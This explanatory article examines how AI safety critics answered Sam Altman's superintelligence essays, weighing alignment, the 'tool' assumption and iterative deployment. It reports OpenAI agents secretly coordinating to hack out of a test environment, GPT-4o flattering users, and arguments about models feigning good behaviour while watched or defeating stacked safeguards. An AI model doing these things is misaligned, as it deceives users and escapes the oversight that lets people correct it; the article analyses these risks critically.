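# How AI safety writers answered Sam Altman's essays on superintelligence

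## What did Altman's three essays say about superintelligence and its dangers?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between September 2024 and February 2025 he published three short essays on his personal website: "The Intelligence Age", "Reflections" and "Three Observations". He told general readers that AI far more capable than people might be only years away, that OpenAI meant to build it, and that it would bring enormous prosperity. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, objected to how little he had written about what could go wrong.

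Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024) describes its mission as building general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. Altman writes in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the founders announced the lab on 11 December 2015 and started work a few weeks later. Also in 2015, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and critics later compared this line with the new essays. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after much of the staff threatened to quit. He still ran the company in September 2026, when he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

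The most persistent critic is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a widely read newsletter with very long weekly roundups of AI news. He cross-posts it to LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled meaning. OpenAI's older definition, which TIME quoted in January 2025, was "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In *Three Observations*, Altman described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. This is a lower bar because the system doesn't have to be autonomous or outperform people.

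Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea in a 2014 book that Altman called the best thing he had seen on the topic. OpenAI's wording has varied. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon defends AI in rare personal* gives an early description, "vastly smarter than humans". According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), the company defined it more strictly in April 2026, as systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI.

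Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. When Altman wrote, nobody knew how to do this for a superintelligent system, and OpenAI had said that it didn't know either. A misaligned system could do harm without malice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave TIME the example of a machine with the reasonable goal of fixing climate change that pursues it by eliminating the human race. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. Safety writers fear that losing control of a superintelligence would be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

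OpenAI calls its approach to the problem iterative deployment. The company releases gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* ties this approach to a change in OpenAI's view of AGI. The company once expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

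### "The Intelligence Age", 23 September 2024

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) made the forecast that made the news: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there. Counting from publication, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, pointed out that anything under 10,000 days might pass as "a few thousand", which stretches the window to February 2052. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026.

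Altman is confident because, in his words, "deep learning worked". Deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and its rivals, trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He adds that the method got predictably better with scale and that people put growing resources into it. He sees no missing ingredient still to be discovered, and he expects more computing power and data to keep producing better systems.

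The danger Altman describes most vividly is a shortage of compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Without enough infrastructure, he writes, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy is to make compute cheap and abundant, which takes a great deal of energy and many chips. Siegler thought the essay's real purpose was to appeal to governments for this infrastructure on the eve of the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate.

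The other harm he describes is disruption at work. He expects labour markets to change significantly, in good and bad ways, but thinks most jobs will change more slowly than most people expect. He has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He writes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the present would find its prosperity unimaginable.

The essay is brief about danger in general. Altman acknowledges that the new age brings complex and very high-stakes challenges, that people must work out how to navigate the risks, and that "It will not be an entirely positive story". He says work on minimising harms should start now, and gives the labour market as his one example. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) picked out another line from the essay as his verdict on the whole subject: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems."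 Altman does not list those problems.

### "Reflections", January 2025

Much of "Reflections" is about OpenAI's past. Altman recalls the launch of ChatGPT, the weekend of his firing (which he calls a "big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included") and the growth in weekly users from about 100 million to more than 300 million. His statements about the future come late and take up a few paragraphs.

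He writes there that OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI" as the company has traditionally understood the term, and that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps by themselves, may "join the workforce". He adds that OpenAI is beginning to aim past AGI at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", because superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people manage alone. TIME noted that OpenAI had until then described its mission as building AGI, not superintelligence, so this looked like a change of purpose. A month earlier, Altman had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner and matter much less than most people expected, and that superintelligence would come long after it.

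Two sentences in the essay are about how to make AI safe, and Mowshowitz quoted both in full in his reply, *OpenAI #10*. In one, Altman says OpenAI still believes that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it "iteratively and gradually", giving society time to adapt and letting the company learn from experience. In the other, he says OpenAI should be a world leader in safety and alignment research and should guide that research with feedback from real-world use. Both sentences rest on the idea that safety knowledge comes from deploying AI, and Altman doesn't distinguish in either one between the chatbots of 2025 and the superintelligence he goes on to announce.

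Near the end, Altman also says he expects everyone to see within a few years how important it is "to act with great care, while still maximizing broad benefit and empowerment", and he concludes that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company". He does not say what that care would involve.

### "Three Observations", 9 February 2025

The last essay does not contain the word "superintelligence". Altman writes of AGI throughout, and calls it in one sense "just another tool" in a long line that runs through electricity, the transistor and the internet. In another sense, he concedes, it is hard not to say that this time is different. (A footnote assures readers that he is not redefining AGI for the purposes of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The assurance had a commercial point: Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest backer, stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once the company reached AGI.)

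The observations of the title are three claims about the economics of AI:

- The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly computing power and data.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
- The social and economic value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows faster than by any constant multiple per step.

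If a model's level is the logarithm of the money spent on it, each equal step up requires multiplying the spending by the same factor. Suppose the logarithm is base 10 and the spending is in dollars. A billion dollars then buys level 9, ten billion level 10, a hundred billion level 11 and a trillion level 12. Going from level 9 to 10 costs an extra $9 billion, while going from 11 to 12 costs an extra $900 billion. Doubling the budget always adds only about 0.3 of a level. These units are arbitrary, but the pattern holds for any logarithm.

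Altman's reason to keep spending, even though each level of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one below it, is his claim about value. If each level were also worth ten times the one below it, value would rise in step with cost. He claims that the multiple itself keeps growing. Once it passes ten, each new level returns more per dollar than the last, so he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". He gives no figures for this claim, although the case for ever-larger spending depends on it. For his claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, he cites scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to the resources behind it, which he says are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

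Altman says the price of using AI at a fixed level of quality falls tenfold a year. As an example, he cites the price per token (a word or fragment of a word), which fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-4o in mid-2024. Even if that drop took a full eighteen months, it works out to about 28-fold a year, well above the rate he states. He puts Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, at a doubling every eighteen months, or about 1.6-fold a year. His price claim is consistent with the rising cost of building the best model, because last year's best model can still become cheap enough to put everywhere.

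Altman asks the reader to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It has no great new ideas and needs a lot of human supervision. He then extends the example to a million such agents in every field of knowledge work. He expects the gains to be uneven, admits that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and suggests a "compute budget" that would entitle everyone on Earth to use a lot of AI.

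Altman ends the essay by writing that by 2035 any one person should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025, and that everyone should have access to "unlimited genius to direct however they can imagine".

Altman writes that there is "a balance between safety and individual empowerment" that involves trade-offs, and that many at OpenAI expect to give people more control over the technology than in the past, including through more open-sourcing (publishing a model so that anyone can run and alter it). He does not want to be reckless, and he expects some unpopular decisions and limits for the sake of AGI safety. But he thinks OpenAI should move towards empowerment as AGI gets closer, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance and control. Here he warns about people using AI to hold too much power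 over others, and does not discuss an AI that acts against everyone's wishes.

### Who answered

In September 2024 Axios reported that some technical experts thought OpenAI's methods would not lead to superintelligence, and that some investors doubted the near-term profits. The safety writers, by contrast, were alarmed because they took Altman's forecast seriously.

Mowshowitz replied to "The Intelligence Age" on 26 September 2024 in a short passage of his long weekly roundup, *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off*. He welcomed the optimism and the explicit timeline, but objected to what he called the "mere tool" assumption, the unstated premise that AI will only do what humans want done with it, however capable it becomes. A day later Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, complained that Altman had not made even a token acknowledgement of concerns about risk. Mowshowitz gave "Reflections" a whole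 post, *OpenAI #10*, in the week it appeared, though much of that post is about the 2023 boardroom fight and a Bloomberg interview that Altman gave at the same time. LessWrong users discussed "Three Observations" in February 2025 in *Altman blog on post AGI world*, where one contributor presented a long comment less as criticism than as a request for help understanding what Altman had written. Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, and Mowshowitz answered it in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*.

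Three complaints recur in these replies, though not every writer makes all of them. The first is that Altman passes over alignment, including the possibility that a superintelligence will not do what people want. The second is that he relies on gradual release to make AI safe, which Mowshowitz in particular thinks cannot be enough for systems smarter than their makers. The third is that he offers no plan for keeping control of the superintelligence he announces, or for keeping the world stable once everybody has a superhuman assistant.

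## Do the essays treat alignment as solved, or leave it out?

Mowshowitz criticized each essay more harshly than the last. In September 2024 he wrote that "The Intelligence Age" took the nature of intelligence "fundamentally unseriously", treated AI as a "mere tool" throughout and left out all the real dangers. In January 2025 he quoted the lines about safety in "Reflections" and wrote, "The silence is deafening." In February he called "Three Observations" a "cartoon villain speech" and accused Altman of lying.

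These criticisms mix three charges: that Altman leaves out the danger, that he takes for granted that AI will only ever do what people want (the tool assumption), and that he claims OpenAI has solved the technical problem. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a writer who thinks alignment is far from solved might still leave it out of an essay about prices, and one who pictures AI as a tool may never have thought of alignment as a problem.

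Mowshowitz thinks solving alignment would not remove the danger either. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 podcast interview, covers his argument that a 95% chance of success at alignment means at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and probably more. Superintelligences that do exactly what people mean would still compete for resources on their owners' behalf, and humans could end up with no power.

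### "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear"

Mowshowitz said Altman was lying about the most important question there is, and he based that accusation on this one sentence of "Three Observations". He answered it with "Do not come to us and pretend that your technical problems are solved".

His reading of the sentence has some support. Altman opens the essay with OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and an AGI that nobody could control would be unlikely to do that. Alignment is a technical problem, so if the road to that goal is technically clear, alignment can't be blocking it. Altman then says that public policy and collective opinion on how to integrate AGI into society still "matter a lot". A reader new to the field could easily conclude that the engineers had nearly finished and only the politics remained.

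Altman may instead mean only that OpenAI can see how to build AGI, which fits the rest of the essay better. His first observation is that developers can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get "continuous and predictable gains", and a month earlier, in "Reflections", he had said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The sentence about the road looks like a looser version of the same forecast. Two paragraphs later he predicts major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety, which would be odd if he thought the work on safety was over.

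OpenAI's later writing also treats the problem as open. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025, "We do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally". An essay that was on OpenAI's website by September 2026 calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models get smarter, they work with higher-level concepts in settings increasingly far from their training, where they can fail to apply the values they learned. The essay's author admits that it can be hard to be sure how the models will act.

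"The Intelligence Age" has a similar sentence: "we will solve the remaining problems". The lawyer and blogger Ralph Losey (2024) went through that essay paragraph by paragraph, and the context he quotes is about scaling. Altman explains that deep learning improves as compute and data grow, concedes that many details are left to figure out, and warns against getting distracted by "any particular challenge" before he makes this promise. He is predicting that the problems will be solved, so he can't be claiming that they already are.

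But Altman's only argument for the prediction is deep learning's record of producing more capable systems. That record is good evidence that systems will keep getting more capable, but much weaker evidence that people will be able to control them. Axios noted that week that generative AI still made things up and behaved unpredictably, after millions of people had used it for nearly two years. Altman's wording doesn't support the charge of lying, but Mowshowitz had noticed a real flaw in both essays, where Altman talks about technical problems in general but gives grounds for optimism about only one kind.

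### The "unpopular" decisions

In the other disputed passage, Altman concedes that there will probably be "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". In the same sentence, he argues for moving towards individual empowerment anyway, as the alternative to authoritarian control.

Mowshowitz took this as a declaration that OpenAI would override the public. In his paraphrase, Altman knows that racing to AGI may look unsafe but will do it anyway, against the overwhelming preferences of people in America and elsewhere, because otherwise China wins. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post thought Altman was alluding to much more ordinary things: OpenAI's models refuse requests, and the company holds back its latest models, keeps information about them to itself and declines to open-source them. The commenter also suspected that OpenAI presents all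 this as safety so that people will get angry at the idea of AGI safety instead of at Altman.

Altman's wording fits the commenter's reading of the decisions better than Mowshowitz's. "Limitations related to AGI safety" most naturally means limits imposed for safety's sake. Altman pairs them with not wanting to be reckless, and contrasts both with empowerment, by which he means giving people more control over the technology. A decision to race ahead would belong on the empowerment side of that contrast. He doesn't mention China, and the authoritarian governments he describes are controlling their own people, not winning a race. "Major decisions" is vague enough to cover almost anything, so Mowshowitz's reading isn't impossible. Nothing in the text supports the commenter's theory about Altman's motive.

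OpenAI has since imposed limits of this kind. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) reports that the company released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to selected cyber defenders first, and then slowed the release of a stronger model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. Altman told users that OpenAI needed a little longer to release it safely. This is what we would expect if the commenter's reading is right, though it doesn't prove what Altman had in mind in February 2025.

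Mowshowitz has a better point about the sentence as a whole. Altman grants the need for safety limits but then argues for giving more AI to more people as AGI approaches, when safety writers would want the limits to tighten. The only danger he weighs in that choice is a government misusing AI. His case would have been harder to make if he had also weighed the chance of losing control of the AI.

### AI as a tool

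The charge that Altman assumes AI will be a tool is the easiest of the three to check, because he describes it that way almost every time he says what it will do. In "The Intelligence Age" it gives people "tools to solve hard problems", and everyone eventually has a personal team of virtual experts. He also expects AI systems to become good enough to help make better next-generation systems. Many safety writers think humans are most likely to lose control at this stage, but Altman still writes that the systems will "help us". In "Reflections" he imagines superintelligence as "superintelligent tools". In "Three Observations" he calls AGI "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness", which implies that it acts only when people use it.

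When Altman concedes that this time may be different, he lists astonishing economic growth, cures for all diseases and more time with family as the differences. Mowshowitz replied that Altman had missed another difference, which is that AI is already turning from a tool into an agent. By default, he argued, it will become a set of entities that compete with people and beat them at everything except being human.

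Mowshowitz stated the objection most fully later in 2025, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to the document in which OpenAI explained its approach to safety. He called this "the biggest crux" between himself and the company. By his account, OpenAI expects humans to go on directing AIs indefinitely, expects the AIs to obey, and thinks designers can ensure both. He wrote that he didn't see how. The two sides therefore disagree about whether engineers can make AIs obedient and keep them obedient as they become much more capable than the people directing them. Altman doesn't address this question in the three essays.

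Mowshowitz also thinks people could lose control of AI that never disobeys. He asked how anyone with the "unlimited genius" Altman promises for 2035 would dare to make a meaningful decision themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. If the AI's judgement is always better, people who keep overruling it will do worse than people who don't, and after a while humans will direct very little.

Altman had held something like the tool picture for a while. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a LessWrong post, quotes him saying in January 2023 that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He could see accidental misuse more clearly. Yet in the same answer he said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work. One LessWrong reader concluded that the two camps in AI safety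 mainly disagree about how hard it is to prevent extreme accidents. Altman could evidently think of AI as something people use and still fear that it would kill everyone. By September 2024, he was describing AI as a tool throughout his writing and no longer expressed that fear there.

A later incident counts against the tool assumption. Platformer describes how OpenAI's agents, during a test, set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking out of the test environment, and set them up again after OpenAI found and deleted them, though nobody at the company wanted them to do this. The agents were far short of superintelligence and OpenAI did catch them, so the incident can't settle whether better training would make stronger systems obedient. But the assumption is supposed to hold however capable AI becomes, and it has already failed with the systems of 2026.

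### What the essays leave out

How much Altman omits is partly a matter of counting.

| Essay | "alignment" | "safety" | "risk" or "risks" | Harms that Altman names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Intelligence Age" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wars over scarce computing power; AI mostly for the rich; disruption at work |
| "Reflections" | 1 | 2 | 0 | None |
| "Three Observations" | 0 | 2 | 0 | Mass surveillance by authoritarian governments; an upset balance between capital and labour |

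Altman doesn't mention loss of control to AI in any of the essays. The closest he comes is the phrase "loss of autonomy" in "Three Observations", where he means people losing autonomy to a government.

Mowshowitz slightly overstates how little Altman says about risk. He wrote that "The Intelligence Age" contained no admission of the real risks, but Altman does mention high-stakes challenges and risks, without saying what they are. Mowshowitz also presented his quotation from "Reflections" as everything Altman said there about safety and existential risk. He left out the sentence just before it, in which Altman says OpenAI is committed to advancing its thinking "on safety and benefits sharing". That sentence doesn't name any danger either, so including it would hardly have helped Altman.

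Other readers noticed the same gap. Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, a German news report on the first essay, mentions critics who complained that Altman left out existential risks. Losey, who admires Altman and thought his predictions deserved to be taken seriously, called the remarks on downsides "lip service" and guessed that darker subjects would have spoiled an intentionally feel-good article. In *Altman blog on post AGI world*, a LessWrong contributor asked for help with "Three Observations" and could find only three coherent interpretations, including that Altman wanted the stock to go up, none of which took the essay's subject seriously.

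The most effective criticism came from Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti put two of Altman's statements side by side, and Mowshowitz reprinted them. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in 2024 he wrote that AI "can cause a significant change in labor markets (good and bad)".

The comparison is a little unfair. Miotti's second quotation starts just after the words "As one example", so it looks like Altman's whole account of the dangers. The 2015 sentence comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post Altman wrote to explain why people should fear machine intelligence. In it, he said an engineered virus was a more certain threat than machine intelligence, but unlikely to destroy every human in the universe. A post on that subject would naturally sound more frightening than an essay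 on prosperity.

But Miotti was right that something had changed, because Altman used to bring up the danger on other occasions too. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports on an interview at an Airbnb conference that June. Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime, and that as president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety. Including the January 2023 interview, he gave at least three warnings over eight years, only one of them in an essay about danger.

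Altman's beliefs may not have changed. In January 2025 Bloomberg asked him whether his sense of the dangers had evolved, and Mowshowitz reprinted the answer. Altman said he still had "roughly the same short-, medium- and long-term risk profiles". He expected serious problems with cybersecurity and biology in the short term. He said the long-term risks were real but hard to imagine precisely, and that the only way to address them was to "ship product and learn". If the answer was sincere, Altman was as worried as before but had stopped writing about it in his essays.

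There are reasonable excuses for leaving alignment out. The essays are short and appeared on Altman's own site. "Three Observations" is explicitly about the economics of AI, and "Reflections" is mostly a memoir that he says he wished he had had more time for. But he thanks three colleagues for reviewing drafts of "Three Observations", and all three had worked on safety at OpenAI: Josh Achiam was its head of mission alignment, Boaz Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment there, and Aleksander Madry had led the team that assesses catastrophic risks. They may not have agreed with every line, but their review makes it unlikely that alignment was missing because nobody involved had thought of it.

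OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, also warns of a "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". One LessWrong writer disagreed with parts of it but praised Altman for explaining his worldview clearly and transparently, and expected posts like it to be extremely useful for discussion of AI safety.

The weakest excuse is that these are personal essays. Altman begins "Three Observations" with "Our mission" and writes as "we" throughout. Siegler observed that the post was apparently personal but read rather like an official OpenAI one and included the company's recent talking points. People were bound to take it as OpenAI's view.

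Mowshowitz also rejected brevity as an excuse. If Altman and his colleagues truly believed what they said about safety, he wrote, he would not expect "this short generic statement" to be their only mention of it in an essay that looks back on nine years and announces superintelligence as the next goal. He repeated the complaint in 2026 in *AI #161 Part 2*, after finding the same generic wording about AI's challenges in Altman's announcement about the OpenAI Foundation's spending.

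His inference about Altman's sincerity from the length of the discussion is shaky, because a chief executive has many reasons to say little about a frightening subject, including investors, regulators and staff morale. But Altman had room to say more. The paragraph on safety in "Reflections" has fewer than a hundred words, while a footnote in which he thanks the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's Brian Chesky for their help on the weekend of his firing is nearly four times as long.

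## Can releasing AI step by step make superintelligence safe?

Most of what Altman says about safety in the essays is about gradual release. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg, in the answer Mowshowitz reprinted, that shipping products and learning from them was the only way to address even the long-term risks. A month later, in "Three Observations", Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly to give society and the technology time to adapt to each other.

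Altman had held this view for years. When OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, he wrote that the company believed in "incremental deployment strategies". In December 2023 he included a more general version in a list of advice: "it's usually ok to be wrong if you iterate quickly". Mowshowitz more or less accepts this for present AI systems, but he thinks superintelligence is an exception.

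### The case for gradual release

OpenAI made the argument at length in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AGI arrived in one sudden jump, OpenAI reasons, developers could only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with much more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator from February 2019 that it feared people would misuse. It now believes that progress is continuous and that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing AI "aids rather than opposes safety".

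The argument is strong because the alternative looks hard. Without experience of real use, researchers have to predict mostly from theory how a system that doesn't exist yet will fail, and OpenAI doesn't assume that theory can predict every problem. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter who disagreed with some of OpenAI's key beliefs had some sympathy for this one. The commenter argued that if we are going to die because nobody can iterate on superintelligence in the usual way, it isn't crazy to conclude that we need to find a way to iterate. Small steps also leave less to guess each time, whereas a company that kept five generations of models to itself and then released the sixth would expose the public to all of that progress at once.

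For gradual release to make superintelligence safe, four things have to be true:

- When something is wrong with a system, people notice it in use.
- Developers can withdraw or repair the system before it does permanent damage.
- What they learn also applies to the next, more capable system.
- They have time to apply it before that system arrives.

### What happened with GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and had restored an earlier version by 2 May. It reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that about 500 million people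 were using ChatGPT each week.

Gradual release worked here much as OpenAI says it should. The fault became obvious within days, and OpenAI could remove it because it ran the model on its own servers. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's forum, the company also added an "alpha" testing phase for later models and decided to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

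But OpenAI could have found the fault before releasing the model. The same summary reports that expert testers had noticed that its behaviour "felt slightly off". OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight, while its offline tests and a limited trial with users looked good. Altman wants feedback from real-world use to guide safety research, but in this case a new training signal based on users' feedback had probably made the flattery worse.

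GPT-4o was also an easy case because it flattered people openly and did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it.

### Why superintelligence may be different

In January 2025, Mowshowitz guessed that gradual release had on balance been better for safety than not doing it, "at least up until this point". But he said it also drives the AI race forward, and the change is gradual enough that too many people fail to notice what is happening. He denied that anyone can align superintelligent systems "primarily by reacting to problems you observe in present systems". He added that even if this could work, OpenAI had given people no reason to trust that it was serious about doing it.

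Altman sees the same small steps as a benefit because they give society time to adapt. Both men could be right, but the time helps only people who realise they need it.

Mowshowitz explained his doubts more fully in March, in his reply to OpenAI's document. He agreed with iterative deployment "at the current margins", given proper precautions. His main objection is that lessons from one system may not apply to the next. AI can improve smoothly while a safety method stops working suddenly, much as water heated at a steady rate boils at a particular temperature. He calls such points phase changes, and thinks several models may already have brought one, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. He expects the most important ones to come later. He argues that safety methods will quite likely fail just when AI becomes capable enough for the failure to be very dangerous, because the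 new capabilities are a key cause of the failure. For example, a model that can fool its overseers can probably also do a lot of damage while they are fooled. If he is right, developers could fix many small problems successfully and still learn little from them about the large one.

Yudkowsky had made the underlying point in September 2024, in a different dispute. His opponent thought that if AI changes continuously, humans must be able to stay in charge. Yudkowsky answered that "Continuous changes do not imply success at alignment". He pointed out that GPT-4 still did strange things even though GPT-3 came before it, and that people often overthrow governments even though physics is continuous.

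He is right about the logic. Continuity gives developers a series of systems to learn from, but it doesn't guarantee that the lessons of one will hold for the next. Developers can only find that out by checking. OpenAI partly agrees. It says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default" and calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

The two sides also draw different lessons from GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the March document but said it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". He had a point, because the GPT-2 release looks a lot like iterative deployment. OpenAI published a small version in February 2019, larger ones over the following months and the full model that November. Mowshowitz recalls that critics at the time wanted the full model immediately,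 when nobody knew what people would do with it. People turned out not to do much with it, but OpenAI learned this while it could still stop. Mowshowitz worries that people who remember only that the company looked silly will wait for visible harm next time, and will then act too late because the technology is growing exponentially.

Mowshowitz also doubts that developers will always be able to undo a release. They already can't undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can keep a copy. A powerful enough system might escape or copy itself elsewhere even if the company never published its weights. Mowshowitz thinks it would be very strange to respond to serious uncertainty about such a system by deploying it. He is less worried about models that stay on a company's own servers, where the company has better options if something goes wrong.

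OpenAI's protection against failures that slip through is to stack several safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail at once. Suppose there are four, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, one act in ten thousand gets past all four. If they all miss the same acts, one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz expects something close to the second case when a very capable model is working against the safeguards, because the skills that get it past one will mostly get it past the others. He would count the four as one extra chance at most. (The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, as nobody knows the real rates for a superintelligence.)

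People might not even notice a problem, because a system with aims of its own, if it understood its situation, would have good reason to behave well for as long as humans could switch it off. Its good behaviour after release would be weak evidence about what it would do later. Tests have the same weakness if a model can tell a test from real use. Watching real use helps with a model that behaves well only in tests, but not with one that is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that future AIs need to hold human values whether or not they believe humans are supervising them.

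There could also be too little time to correct mistakes. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman imagines using AI to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". A decade in a month is 120 times the normal pace, so three days would bring about as much progress as a year does now. OpenAI was quick to start withdrawing the GPT-4o update, but even that took three days. Safety research might speed up too. OpenAI believes that developers can use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, though it says this is "not yet proven".

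OpenAI's argument works only if all four conditions hold for every system up to and including the first one that could do irreparable harm, so the critics are right if any condition fails even once. This doesn't mean that building the same systems and keeping them secret would be safer, and Mowshowitz doesn't claim that it would.

Altman may no longer think that releasing superintelligence is the way to make it safe. In June 2025 he suggested that the best path might be to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Releasing weaker systems could still help solve alignment, but this plan requires solving it before the wide release begins.

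### The condition OpenAI set in 2023

Altman had once written, in "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), that OpenAI might stop releasing models in this way. He said the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". His examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. He also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

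Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares, who at the time led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on aligning AI smarter than humans. Soares liked much of it, including the promise to operate as if the risks were existential. But he found the condition too vague to understand fully and asked Altman to clarify it. The published version adds only the words "around continuous deployment".

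OpenAI also changed a claim in the draft that it had to deploy weaker systems to "avoid" a situation where humanity has one shot to get it right. Soares replied that this wouldn't help with the one-shot problems he expected, and in the final text the word is "minimize". He later wrote more bluntly that solving such problems would take a lot more than deploying weak systems, and that no leading lab seemed on track to acquire what else was needed. He also pointed out that developers can learn from a system without releasing it, by studying how it works inside. He thought researchers could have spent years on such work even if nobody had built a stronger model.

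In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. OpenAI's promise is open to this comparison because it sets no threshold for taking effect, so the company decides for itself when to act on it.

None of the three essays repeats the condition, so someone who read only them would not learn that OpenAI had said it might change course. "The Intelligence Age" and "Reflections" don't discuss when to withhold a model. "Three Observations" comes closest, because it predicts some safety limits. But it also calls for more empowerment as AGI approaches, whereas OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "As our systems get closer to AGI, we are becoming increasingly cautious". A company could do both by giving people more control over most models while holding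 back a few.

The March 2025 document restores part of the condition. OpenAI says that the risks of a model may become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It would then look for ways to reduce them, and might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release things the AI has made instead of the AI itself. The document gives more detail than the 2023 text about what OpenAI would do, but not about when it would do it. It also no longer mentions the unsafe race, although that is the first drawback of gradual release that Mowshowitz names. In his reply, he wrote that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

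By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was going further than the 2023 condition. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if needed, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Holding back scaling would limit which models OpenAI builds as well as which ones it releases.

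### Learning inside the company

An OpenAI safety researcher defended the approach on LessWrong after the company started a blog about its alignment research. In the first post, *Hello World*, the company said it studies how to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A LessWrong commenter was sad to see the decision to develop such AI presented as settled, and had hoped the safety team would first try to find out whether it could be done safely.

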